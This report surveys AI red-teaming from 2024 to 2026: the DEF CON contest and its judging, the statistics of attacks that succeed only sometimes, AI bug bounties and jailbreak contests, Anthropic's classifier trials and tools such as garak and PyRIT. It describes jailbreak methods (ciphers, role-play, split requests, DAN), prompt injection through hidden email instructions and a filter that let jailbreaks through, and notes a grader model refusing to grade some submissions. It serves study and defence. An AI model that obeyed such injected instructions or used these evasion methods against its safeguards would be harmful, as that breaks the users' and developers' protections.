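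The 495 participants filed 200 reports. *To Err is AI* lists a total payout of $7,400, while DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack*, a report on the convention, lists $7,850 paid to 48 people. By the Almanack's figures, winners averaged about $164 and about nine in ten participants received nothing.

Judging also took a lot of work. *To Err is AI* compares each decision to a small peer review, and CSET (2024) observed that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend. They stopped accepting languages other than English because they had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean. Spot checks also found reports whose arguments did not match their data. The organizers recommended that vendors build their reporting around systematic flaws, pay small, limited rewards for single examples, and publish successful reports for newcomers to copy.

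The contest also tested some of its organizers' own ideas. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, had co-written *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which proposed extending coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities to other flaws in models. Because the developer was friendly and had staff in the room, the results are better evidence of how hard these reports are to write and judge than of how a commercial vendor would treat them.

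### Outputs that vary between runs

A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* pointed out that this makes a single failure easy to find. A system that behaves properly 99 percent of the time will fail, on average, once in 100 tries.

If an attack works 1 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A criminal who tries 100 times will therefore probably get the forbidden answer. But a bounty program that requires 50 percent reproducibility would pay a tester nothing for reporting the same attack.

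Showing that an attack no longer works is harder still. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 tries would all fail about 5 percent of the time. So a tester who sees no success in 300 tries can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 100 tries | At least one success in 1,000 tries | Tries without a success needed to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence |
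|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. A tester who rewords the prompt after each refusal may do much better.

Similar arithmetic explains why the contest's judges wanted so many samples. Shea-Blymyer wondered whether the card should change if the model refused only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people. A tester who asked 20 such questions and got two answers would measure a 90 percent refusal rate, but a model that really refused 95 percent would do at least that badly in about 26 percent of such tests. Ten answers to 100 questions would give the same measured rate, but the 95 percent model would do at least that badly in only about 3 percent of tests.

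Even that could mislead if the tester had gone looking for a bad result. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* warned that "Lying with statistics is possible on both sides." A tester who checked results for 35 groups of people could expect one to look that bad by chance. Developers can also make a model look better by reporting an average that hides poor results for one group.

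Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. The paper draws an analogy with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Jailbreak studies make a similar mistake when they compare the success rate for single tries with the rate for the best of many tries. The attack in the example above would score 1 percent on the first measure and 63 percent on the second.

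Researchers also often use another model to judge which answers count as successes. Suppose that model wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless answers as harmful. An attack that never worked would then appear to succeed on 2 percent of single tries. If each attempt consisted of 100 tries and counted as a success when any one of them was marked harmful, the same attack would appear to succeed about 87 percent of the time.

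Large samples do not solve these problems. In a 2025 contest, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). That rate of about 3.4 percent combines results from all the models, 44 kinds of harmful behavior, and participants who presumably varied widely in skill, so it isn't the chance that a particular model will fail.

Random outputs make it harder for professional red-teamers to prove a failure than to find one. A good tester now needs some statistics and enough access to run the same prompt hundreds of times. Not all red-teamers see this as their job. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) includes "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among its lessons from work at Microsoft. A red team that finds a new kind of failure has done something useful even if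 others have to measure how often that failure happens.

### Flaws that depend on a policy

A software bug usually violates a specification, or an expectation too obvious to write down, such as that strangers shouldn't be able to read your email. A language model can cause harm while doing exactly what its developer built it to do, which is predict plausible text. *To Err is AI* cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing cases that a chatbot had invented. No attacker was involved, and language models are known to invent facts. Whether these were flaws depends on what the developers had said the chatbots were for.

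Shea-Blymyer's winning report had the same difficulty. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants had not seen, so OLMo's answers were either a flaw or a prohibited use, depending on the document. The immediate fix was to change the model card, which might deter a careful lawyer from relying on OLMo but would not stop it from summarizing laws that don't exist.

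Testers also needed statistical proof partly because of how the policy was written. The organizers stated many of the card's claims as percentages, and a single answer to a toxic question can't disprove a claim that a model refuses 95 percent of such questions, though it would disprove a claim that the model never answers them.

This gives developers considerable power over testers' work. A company can promise less so that a failure no longer counts as a flaw, and a tester who finds something the policy doesn't cover may have no claim to payment. Companies now tend to advertise models as good for almost anything and rule out uses after something goes wrong. They could instead list the uses they support and treat all others as unapproved. *To Err is AI* concludes that a combination of the two is probably best. With a list of approved uses, testers would know where to look, but a company could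 also disown a use that it knows is common.

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Programmers can often fix a security bug with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have studied the altered pictures that fool image recognizers for more than a decade with little progress. A developer can retrain a chatbot to refuse more often or add a filter for suspicious prompts. Both make attacks succeed less often, but the model still has the knowledge and the tendency to follow instructions that made the attacks possible.

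Reducing the rate is still worthwhile. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a criminal needs 1,000 tries instead of 100 for a 63 percent chance of success. That could be a serious obstacle if the company bans accounts after a few dozen suspicious prompts, but less of an obstacle if the criminal can automate the attack and open new accounts cheaply. In the *Almanack*, Cattell describes the goal of AI security as making any break "expensive and short lived", since preventing all breaks is unrealistic.

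Testers can therefore expect plenty of work, but it is harder to tell when it is finished. A company that claims to have cut an attack's success rate to 0.1 percent would need about 3,000 tries without a success to support the claim. It must also decide whether a reworded version of an old jailbreak is a new discovery. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends treating an unfixable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Computer security already does this with two catalogs, CWE for types of weakness and CVE for individual vulnerabilities. This distinction would let a company pay for an attack without claiming to have fixed the whole class. But two jailbreaks can differ by one sentence, so a company would need a rule for whether the second finder deserves credit.

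Some people at DEF CON doubted that finding more attacks was helping at all. The *Almanack* argued, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", that a collection of great hacks had not made AI systems secure. It called for developers to decide systematically what a system should and shouldn't do, then test the system against those decisions. Cattell still wanted more outside testing, through disclosure programs like those for software, and thought paid hackers could do "an amazing job".

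The contest's organizers later had doubts about the tests behind the model card too. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, they acknowledged that they had assumed those tests were accurate, even though faulty tests could give false assurance about a model. They planned a third contest that would pay people to find errors in the tests.

### One attack, several companies

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze another contest, in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading models with prompt injections. They made over 250,000 attempts and broke every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack often worked on other models and in other situations. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the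 reverse was not true. CAISI thought the models might share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

Fixing a flaw in one company's model doesn't protect other companies' models. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind disclosed that asking ChatGPT to repeat something endlessly could make it reveal names, email addresses and phone numbers from its training data. OpenAI patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Google did this even though its own researchers had found the flaw in ChatGPT, so a small developer without such researchers is even less likely to learn of it in time.

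At the 2024 convention, the Hugging Face researcher Avijit Ghosh told Fortune that these bugs got reported only because OpenAI and Google were "big and famous" (Goldman, 2024, *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance*). He said that someone who found one in a startup's model could disclose it publicly only by posting on Twitter.

Security researchers have long dealt with vulnerabilities that affect several vendors. Those vendors often use the same piece of software, so a coordinator can work out whom to warn. With AI models, someone may have to try the attack on each one to learn which are vulnerable. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, calls coordination across several AI systems a particular challenge. An attack on the most robust model is probably the most valuable to the finder, since it may also work on the others. But if the first company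 to pay for it demands secrecy, the finder can't warn the other companies or ask them for payment.

### Severity and publication

A security tester can often judge a bug by what it lets an intruder do, such as read a file or take control of a machine. A jailbreak produces text, and its danger depends on what the text adds to what the attacker could have learned elsewhere. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* repeats a criticism that jailbreak studies ignore this and focus on small gains in attack success rate. If a web search returns the same instructions, the jailbreak mainly embarrasses the company. But if the answer corrects a mistake that would have ruined a chemical weapon, it could be extremely dangerous, even if only a chemist would recognize why.

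The judges at DEF CON had to decide whether chemical formulas were for dangerous or illegal substances. Sometimes an answer was harmful only if the user had a bad purpose, and some images of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. *To Err is AI* recommends that a company that can't judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use.

Severity can also change without anyone finding a new attack. A jailbreak that gets poor chemistry advice from one model may get good advice from its successor. A tester paid by severity may therefore need a specialist to judge how severe a finding is, and that assessment may not hold for the next model.

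Publishing model failures is risky for related reasons. AI Village had promised to publish every report, prompt and answer immediately after the contest. That was reasonable for a small open model that anyone could already download and test, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that produced working weapon instructions. Publishing a software exploit also helps criminals, but the exploit loses much of its value once users install the patch. Dangerous instructions remain dangerous after the company repairs its model, and the jailbreak may still work on a competitor's. If the model is open, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests that such flaws may need longer delays before publication and coordination among more people.

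Secrecy makes it harder for testers to build a reputation. Security researchers have long built theirs by publishing detailed accounts of what they found and how. A tester who has to withhold both the prompt and the answer can describe only the type of attack and how often it worked, and readers can't check either. An AI tester looking for the next job therefore relies more on confirmation from the company or an independent judge.

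### The case for keeping it within security

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that none of this justifies a separate profession. It calls AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of red-teaming in computer security. It reasons that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only the model, or ignores it, won't behave like a real attacker. It also argues that security teams can adapt to AI because they have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, and that extending their existing rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools would be cheaper than starting again.

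The paper also points out that computer security has flaws that can't be fixed. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general patch. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. In both cases, engineers block the specific attacks they can, make others harder to carry out, and add layers of defense. Cattell proposes a similar approach for AI models.

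Some attacks on ordinary software also work only some of the time. An attack on a race condition, for example, may succeed only if two operations happen in a particular order, perhaps once in thousands of tries. But one success proves the bug, because the program should never allow it. Chance alone therefore doesn't distinguish AI flaws from software bugs. The larger difference arises when a developer promises only that a model will behave well most of the time.

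People who favor separate institutions want dedicated disclosure centers and bounty programs for AI, and worry that security practices would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* answers them well on unfixable flaws and on the need to test whole systems. It is less convincing on bias and dangerous knowledge, where it recommends consulting psychologists, sociologists, chemists and virologists. Those specialists would help, but they would also make the work less like the security testing the paper wants to extend. Several of its authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT. They know the security disclosure system well and may be inclined to favor extending it.

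Much of what people call an AI failure is an ordinary bug in the product around the model. Suppose a shop's chatbot shows a customer's order to anyone who types in the order number. The software doesn't check who is asking, so one demonstration proves the bug and a programmer can fix it. If the same chatbot sometimes insults customers with foreign names, the cause is probably in the model. A tester would need many conversations to show a pattern, and retraining might only make the insults rarer.

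Prompt injection often involves both. A model that obeys a command hidden in an email has a weakness that nobody knows how to remove completely. But the product's designers decide whether that model can also send money without asking the user, and they can prevent this with conventional code, which limits the damage even when the attack works.

Even the organizers had trouble separating the two kinds of failure at DEF CON. While processing reports, they discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. OLMo could still comply, because the filter did not block the answer. Many of the reported jailbreaks reflected this setup, which participants could not see. An outside tester in that position can report what the whole product did, but only someone with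 access to its design can tell whether to retrain the model or change a setting.

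## 2024 to 2026: bug bounties and prize contests for jailbreaks

Software companies had been paying strangers for bug reports for almost 29 years when the DEF CON contest opened in August 2024. A University of Fribourg timeline dates the first bug bounty to October 10, 1995, when Netscape offered users rewards for finding bugs in a test version of its web browser. The security company iDefense later began buying vulnerabilities from hackers, an idea one of them recalls in Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*. Google has run a bounty continuously since November 2010, and Facebook, Yahoo and eventually Microsoft started their own. Decipher's *Uprising in the Valley* describes how independent platforms grew out of these programs to receive and sort hackers' reports for other companies. Two of those platforms now serve AI developers, with HackerOne running Anthropic's jailbreak bounties and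 Bugcrowd hosting OpenAI's public programs.

*Bounty Everything*, a Data & Society report by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens, calls the hunters' work piecework. Companies pay hunters for each bug, on terms that vary greatly, and hunters earn nothing for unsuccessful searches or for bugs the company rejects. Hunters told Ellis and Stevens that the programs accepted all kinds of people but denied them the job security and access that a company's own security staff had. The Saltzman Institute puts the number of interviews at more than 40, enough to show what hunters complained about but not what they typically earned.

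### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and paid up to $20,000 for security flaws. OpenAI told researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

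In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some of those problems but still excludes jailbreaks. It mainly covers AI agents, models that can take actions for a user, such as browsing the web or sending email. Testers can earn a reward for showing that hidden text makes an agent leak its user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for ways to extract its proprietary information or get around an account ban.

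ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an attacker must also be able to use the flaw to cause material harm, and that OpenAI must be able to fix it through a clear set of steps. Testers may use only their own test accounts as victims. Problems that are easy to find or already widely known don't qualify, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

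These rules save OpenAI much of the work that kept the DEF CON judges busy all weekend, but they also exclude real flaws. A sociologist who showed that a chatbot scored job applicants differently by race would probably earn nothing, because her finding involves no attacker and has no simple fix.

Google's rules are stricter about model output. Google (2023) had already excluded harmful uses of AI that were possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online. In October 2025 it opened a separate AI program that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which users can report from inside the product instead. Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's account,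 leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters. A tester who uses a prompt injection for one of these attacks presumably has to show the damage as well as the prompt.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, but only universal ones. It offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (Anthropic, *Model safety bug bounty*) and up to $25,000 in 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The maximum in 2026 is $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). Accepted testers receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters. Payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

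OpenAI has a separate bounty for biology. In its 2025 bounty for GPT-5, testers had to find one prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* set the same prizes for its ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions but kept the $25,000 prize. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

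OpenAI can pay much more for ordinary security flaws than for those covered by its Safety Bug Bounty, which had a maximum reward of $7,500 at its launch, according to Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit. OpenAI raised its top security reward to $100,000 in March 2025, and in November 2026 it added bonuses that could bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Most critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT still have a base reward of no more than $30,000. Hunters can earn extra for a high-quality report or for regular contributions. OpenAI also planned an AI-powered security "sprint" with outside researchers, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

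| Program | What it covers | What a tester must show | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Security flaws in OpenAI's products | A flaw whose severity sets the base reward, with a bonus for a high-quality report | $172,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Material harm and a clear fix; a hijacking must work at least half the time | $7,500 |
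| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for biology | A jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of questions | $50,000 |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of models | The harmful effect, in a product on Google's list | $20,000 in SecurityWeek's account, $30,000 in TechRadar's |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Detailed answers to a set of questions | $35,000 |

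The two figures for Google may differ because the higher one includes bonuses.

Both biology programs select their testers and require a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic lets participants say that the program exists and that they belong to it, so they can list it on a résumé. They need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, while Anthropic may use or publish their submissions indefinitely. Anthropic also decides what counts as a success at its "sole criteria and discretion".

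### Why universal jailbreaks are worth more

Ordinary jailbreaks are too plentiful to buy one at a time, as the DEF CON organizers found. A large company that paid for each one could expect to review thousands of reports, many of them describing the same trick in different words. Many would also be unimportant, such as OpenAI's examples of a model that uses rude language or repeats facts anyone could find with a search engine.

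A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one that works for only one question because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone trying to grow a dangerous germ would have dozens of questions, some of which would arise only after an experiment failed. A universal jailbreak would let them keep asking. If each question needed its own jailbreak, the work would take longer, and every failed attempt would give the company another chance to notice.

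Universal jailbreaks are also easier to judge and act on. A fixed list of questions gives every tester the same target. The company can use a successful attack to improve its classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block forbidden material. This makes a universal jailbreak more like a software bug, although fixing one attack doesn't rule out others.

Anthropic had another reason to pay, because its safety policy at the time let it release models with dangerous knowledge of weapons only if its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A bounty was a way to find out, before criminals tried, whether skilled people could get past those safeguards.

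But the money also influences what testers look for. A tester who finds a new way to get weapons advice may earn $50,000, while one who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice to distressed users may earn nothing, even if that failure happens far more often. Companies have to hire people to find the second kind of failure.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials in which outside jailbreakers tested the company's classifiers. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on artificial examples written from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

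In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. The prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by only 0.38 percentage points, but the system still used 23.7 percent more computing power than it did without them.

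The public could try this version from February 3 to 10, 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 jailbreakers, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. More people may have tried, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first level, which suggests it did not count those who failed there.

Four entries passed all eight levels, all in the last two of the contest's seven days. They used techniques such as ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic judged the jailbreak used by one team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, to be universal. Another entry's jailbreak was a borderline case. Valen Tagliabue, the contest winner with a background in psychology, was the first to finish.

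Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added $25,000 for the other two finishers, for a total of $55,000. The first two prizes add up to $30,000, so they were probably the bounty that Pliny refused to enter. Anthropic's own account supports part of the complaint about faulty judging. The automated grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and about 10 percent on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26 percent of submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. It regraded the work of two people who had been stuck on the last level.

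Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement for the company's earlier classifiers that is harder to evade. Attackers had split dangerous requests into innocent-looking pieces or told the model to answer in code words. The old classifiers often missed this because they checked questions and answers separately. The new system first uses a lightweight probe to check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, then sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. This adds only about 1 percent to the computation required, and in a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless questions.

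Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be about a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. A separate test with human attackers provides better evidence. In that test, reading both sides of a conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half.

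Some successful jailbreaks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent under some of them, so a person who got past the filters might receive instructions that didn't work. The drop varied widely, and Anthropic therefore expected that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduced the model's performance less.

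### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, sells testing to AI developers and runs the Arena, a public website for jailbreaking contests. The Arena opened in September 2024. In its first contest, participants jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually jailbreak those within about a day.

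Later contests tested agents, including Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which produced 62,000 successful attacks. In Anthropic's public challenge, only four entries got through after 300,000 chats, but the two contests tested different things. Anthropic had built a filter for one narrow subject and required detailed answers to eight questions, while Gray Swan's contestants could try to cause many kinds of harmful behavior. A company can make weapons advice very hard to get while its agents remain easy to trick in other ways.

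Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, which was due to add new scenarios each week until November 2. Participants worked in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitored in case an agent broke out. The rules required a person to supervise each agent, and Gray Swan said it would ban anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

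The Arena's Discord channel had grown to about 15,000 members, though that is a poor measure of how many people compete regularly. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude, GPT-5* calls them security professionals, but the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to red-team the leading models had shrunk. Models had become harder to break, he said, and attacking an agent took more technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer. He said the Discord community would be shrinking too if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people interested. Even so, he thought an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has permanent challenges for beginners and training certificates,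 and Gray Swan invites some of the best performers to work on tests for its clients.

### What a contest measures

A successful attack proves that someone can break a model under the contest's rules, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the result depends on who took part and how hard they tried. If fewer capable people enter each year, a model may last longer without being any safer. Gray Swan could check for this by including an old model in each new contest. If the old model also lasts longer than before, the contestants have probably become weaker.

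Prizes also complicate the comparison. In Anthropic's public challenge, the first complete success came three days after the company offered cash. The money may have attracted better jailbreakers or persuaded participants to keep going, or participants may have needed six days anyway. One contest isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Contest conditions also differ from those of a real attack. Anthropic pointed out that participants learned at once from its grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do during a real attack. On the other hand, criminals can take longer than a week and don't have to explain their methods. Gray Swan's public Arena uses only models with their safeguards in place, but the company also tests some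 models without them in private arenas, where it vets the participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements.

Contests are most useful for finding new attacks and estimating how much effort a jailbreak takes, and less useful for certifying that a model is safe. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes and got new attacks, which it could train against, and an estimate of the effort required.

### Whether anyone can live on it

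Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the gaming company Blizzard Entertainment, made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He had a salary to live on and told Forbes that he had started for fun, partly because he enjoyed watching the models fail.

Anthropic's public challenge paid an average of about $15 per hour of work, roughly the minimum that its crowdworkers could earn in 2022. But the crowdworkers were all paid, while all the challenge's prize money went to the four successful entries. If finding one universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours, Anthropic's current maximum reward of $35,000 would average less than $10 an hour across everyone searching. Skilled testers would earn more than that average, but the newer classifiers have probably made jailbreaks take longer to find.

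The totals for whole programs are small as well. Google had paid just over $430,000 for reports about its AI products in about two years, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Split between two people, that would be only a little over $100,000 a year each. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in its first three years. That is about 11 a month among hunters worldwide.

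OpenAI's higher security rewards could change this for a few people, mostly those who can find ordinary software flaws. Jailbreakers have few buyers for their work, and some of the prizes go only to the first person to succeed, even though the second may have done just as much work.

For most jailbreakers, a prize is extra income or a way to get noticed. Steady pay is more likely to come from the contract work that Gray Swan and the AI companies offer to people who do well. The bug bounty hunters whom Ellis and Stevens interviewed were in a similar position, except that AI companies buy a much narrower range of findings.

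## 2024 to 2026: shared methods and open-source tools

A contest gives every tester the same target and the same definition of success. Outside contests, a client who hires two red teams can compare their results only if both follow similar methods. Penetration testers developed such methods over decades, and AI red-teamers have been trying to catch up.

In a penetration test, the client and the testers usually start by agreeing on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the limits and the legal terms. The testers then scan the network, work out which weaknesses an intruder could use, exploit some of them and write a report. Written guides describe how to do this, including an open manual that Pete Herzog and others published in 2003. Because firms share these stages and the names of common weaknesses, a client can compare one firm's report with another's.

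Free tools made security testing easier to learn. Nmap lists the machines on a network and the services they offer. Metasploit packages known exploits, so a beginner can run an attack without writing one. Criminals use such tools too, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that they help defenders more, who can find and fix weaknesses before a product is in use. Security teams also use them to deal with the easy problems first and leave the harder ones for people.

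### An engagement from start to finish

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that can read and send employees' email and open private files. The red team starts with a threat model, which describes the system, who might misuse it and how, and what harm would follow. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars might give its testers lockpicks, while one worried about someone talking an employee into opening the vault might give them personnel files. The company in this example worries that an outsider will email hidden instructions that make the assistant forward private files.

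Two public references help at this stage, though neither identifies the attack that would hurt the company most. MITRE ATLAS is a catalog of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems. According to Microsoft (2025), it grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft's red team helped create. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, also maintains ATT&CK, the equivalent catalog for computer security. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the main classes of attack, so that different teams can use the same names for them.

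The next step is to set the rules of engagement. For the email assistant, they might restrict testers to dummy accounts, forbid messages to real customers and name someone who can stop the test. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that the client also grant legal protection, allow publication after a delay and settle who will tell other affected companies about a flaw. If the testing involves disturbing material, the client should also provide recovery services. OWASP's guide to generative AI red-teaming is useful throughout an engagement because it describes a process, rather than listing attacks or providing a program to run them.

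The team then writes a malicious email by hand and uses software to produce hundreds of variants, in other languages or with the instructions in code. To make scoring easy, the team plants a fake salary list containing a unique number. The attack has worked if that number reaches an outside mailbox, which a simple program can check. Scoring would be much harder if the company were worried about bad legal advice, because someone who knows the law would have to read each answer.

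A useful report gives the exact emails, the number of tries, the assistant's version, the damage and a suggested fix. CSET found that tools produce anything from complete logs to a single success rate. The logs let another team check the work but quickly become too long to read. A success rate is easy to compare but hides differences between individual answers.

Suppose the company decides that the assistant must ask before sending files outside. The team repeats the old attacks, tries new ones, and checks that the assistant can still send ordinary email. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that without this kind of follow-up, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Even a good retest covers the assistant only as it was that day, since the model's developer may change the model a week later.

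### What garak, PyRIT and Inspect do

The three tools divide the work in much the same way but use different names for the parts.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system under test | Generator | Target | Model |
| The attack or test | Probe | Dataset, technique and converter | Dataset and solver |
| The judge of each answer | Detector | Scorer | Scorer |

In garak, "generator" means the model that generates the answers, not the part that generates the attacks.

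garak is a scanner that NVIDIA maintains. Leon Derczynski and Nanna Inie, who had interviewed the early jailbreakers, were among the authors of the paper that introduced it. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares the program to Nmap and Metasploit. By default, it runs every probe it has against a model and collects ten answers to each prompt. One family of probes contains versions of DAN, the jailbreak that people once copied from Reddit, so a tester can now run it with a single command.

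An example in garak's documentation shows why a lower failure rate doesn't always mean a safer model. ChatGPT was much more vulnerable than an older OpenAI model to attacks hidden in encoded text, but the older model may have scored better only because it was worse at decoding the text.

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, on February 22, 2024, for security professionals and machine learning engineers (Microsoft, 2024). The tester chooses a target and an objective, and a converter can rewrite a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by putting it in code. PyRIT can send one prompt or hold a longer conversation, in which another AI model may play the attacker. It also stores the exchanges for later analysis.

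Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models, and red-teaming is one of its uses. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. CSET notes that teams have to supply their own data and code to build a custom test, but the institute also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with Inspect.

CSET described garak as a convenient tool with a fixed threat model and little flexibility. That description is now dated. Cankurt reports in *Garak* that version 0.15.0 added a probe that attacks over several turns and another that tests the tools available to an AI agent.

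### When the scorer is wrong

Garak's detectors and PyRIT's scorers decide whether an attack has succeeded, so their mistakes make the results wrong. For example, garak's test mode includes a dummy model that always returns an empty answer. The dummy fails any test that expects a model to correct a false claim, although it hasn't endorsed the claim. A product whose filter blanked out every answer to such a claim would presumably fail too, even though its user would never see a falsehood.

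AI scorers can classify answers by meaning better than keyword searches can, but they also make mistakes. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 1,000 answers, and the scorer flags 90 percent of the successes but also 5 percent of the harmless answers. It will flag about 9 real successes and 50 harmless answers, for a reported success rate of 5.9 percent instead of the true 1 percent.

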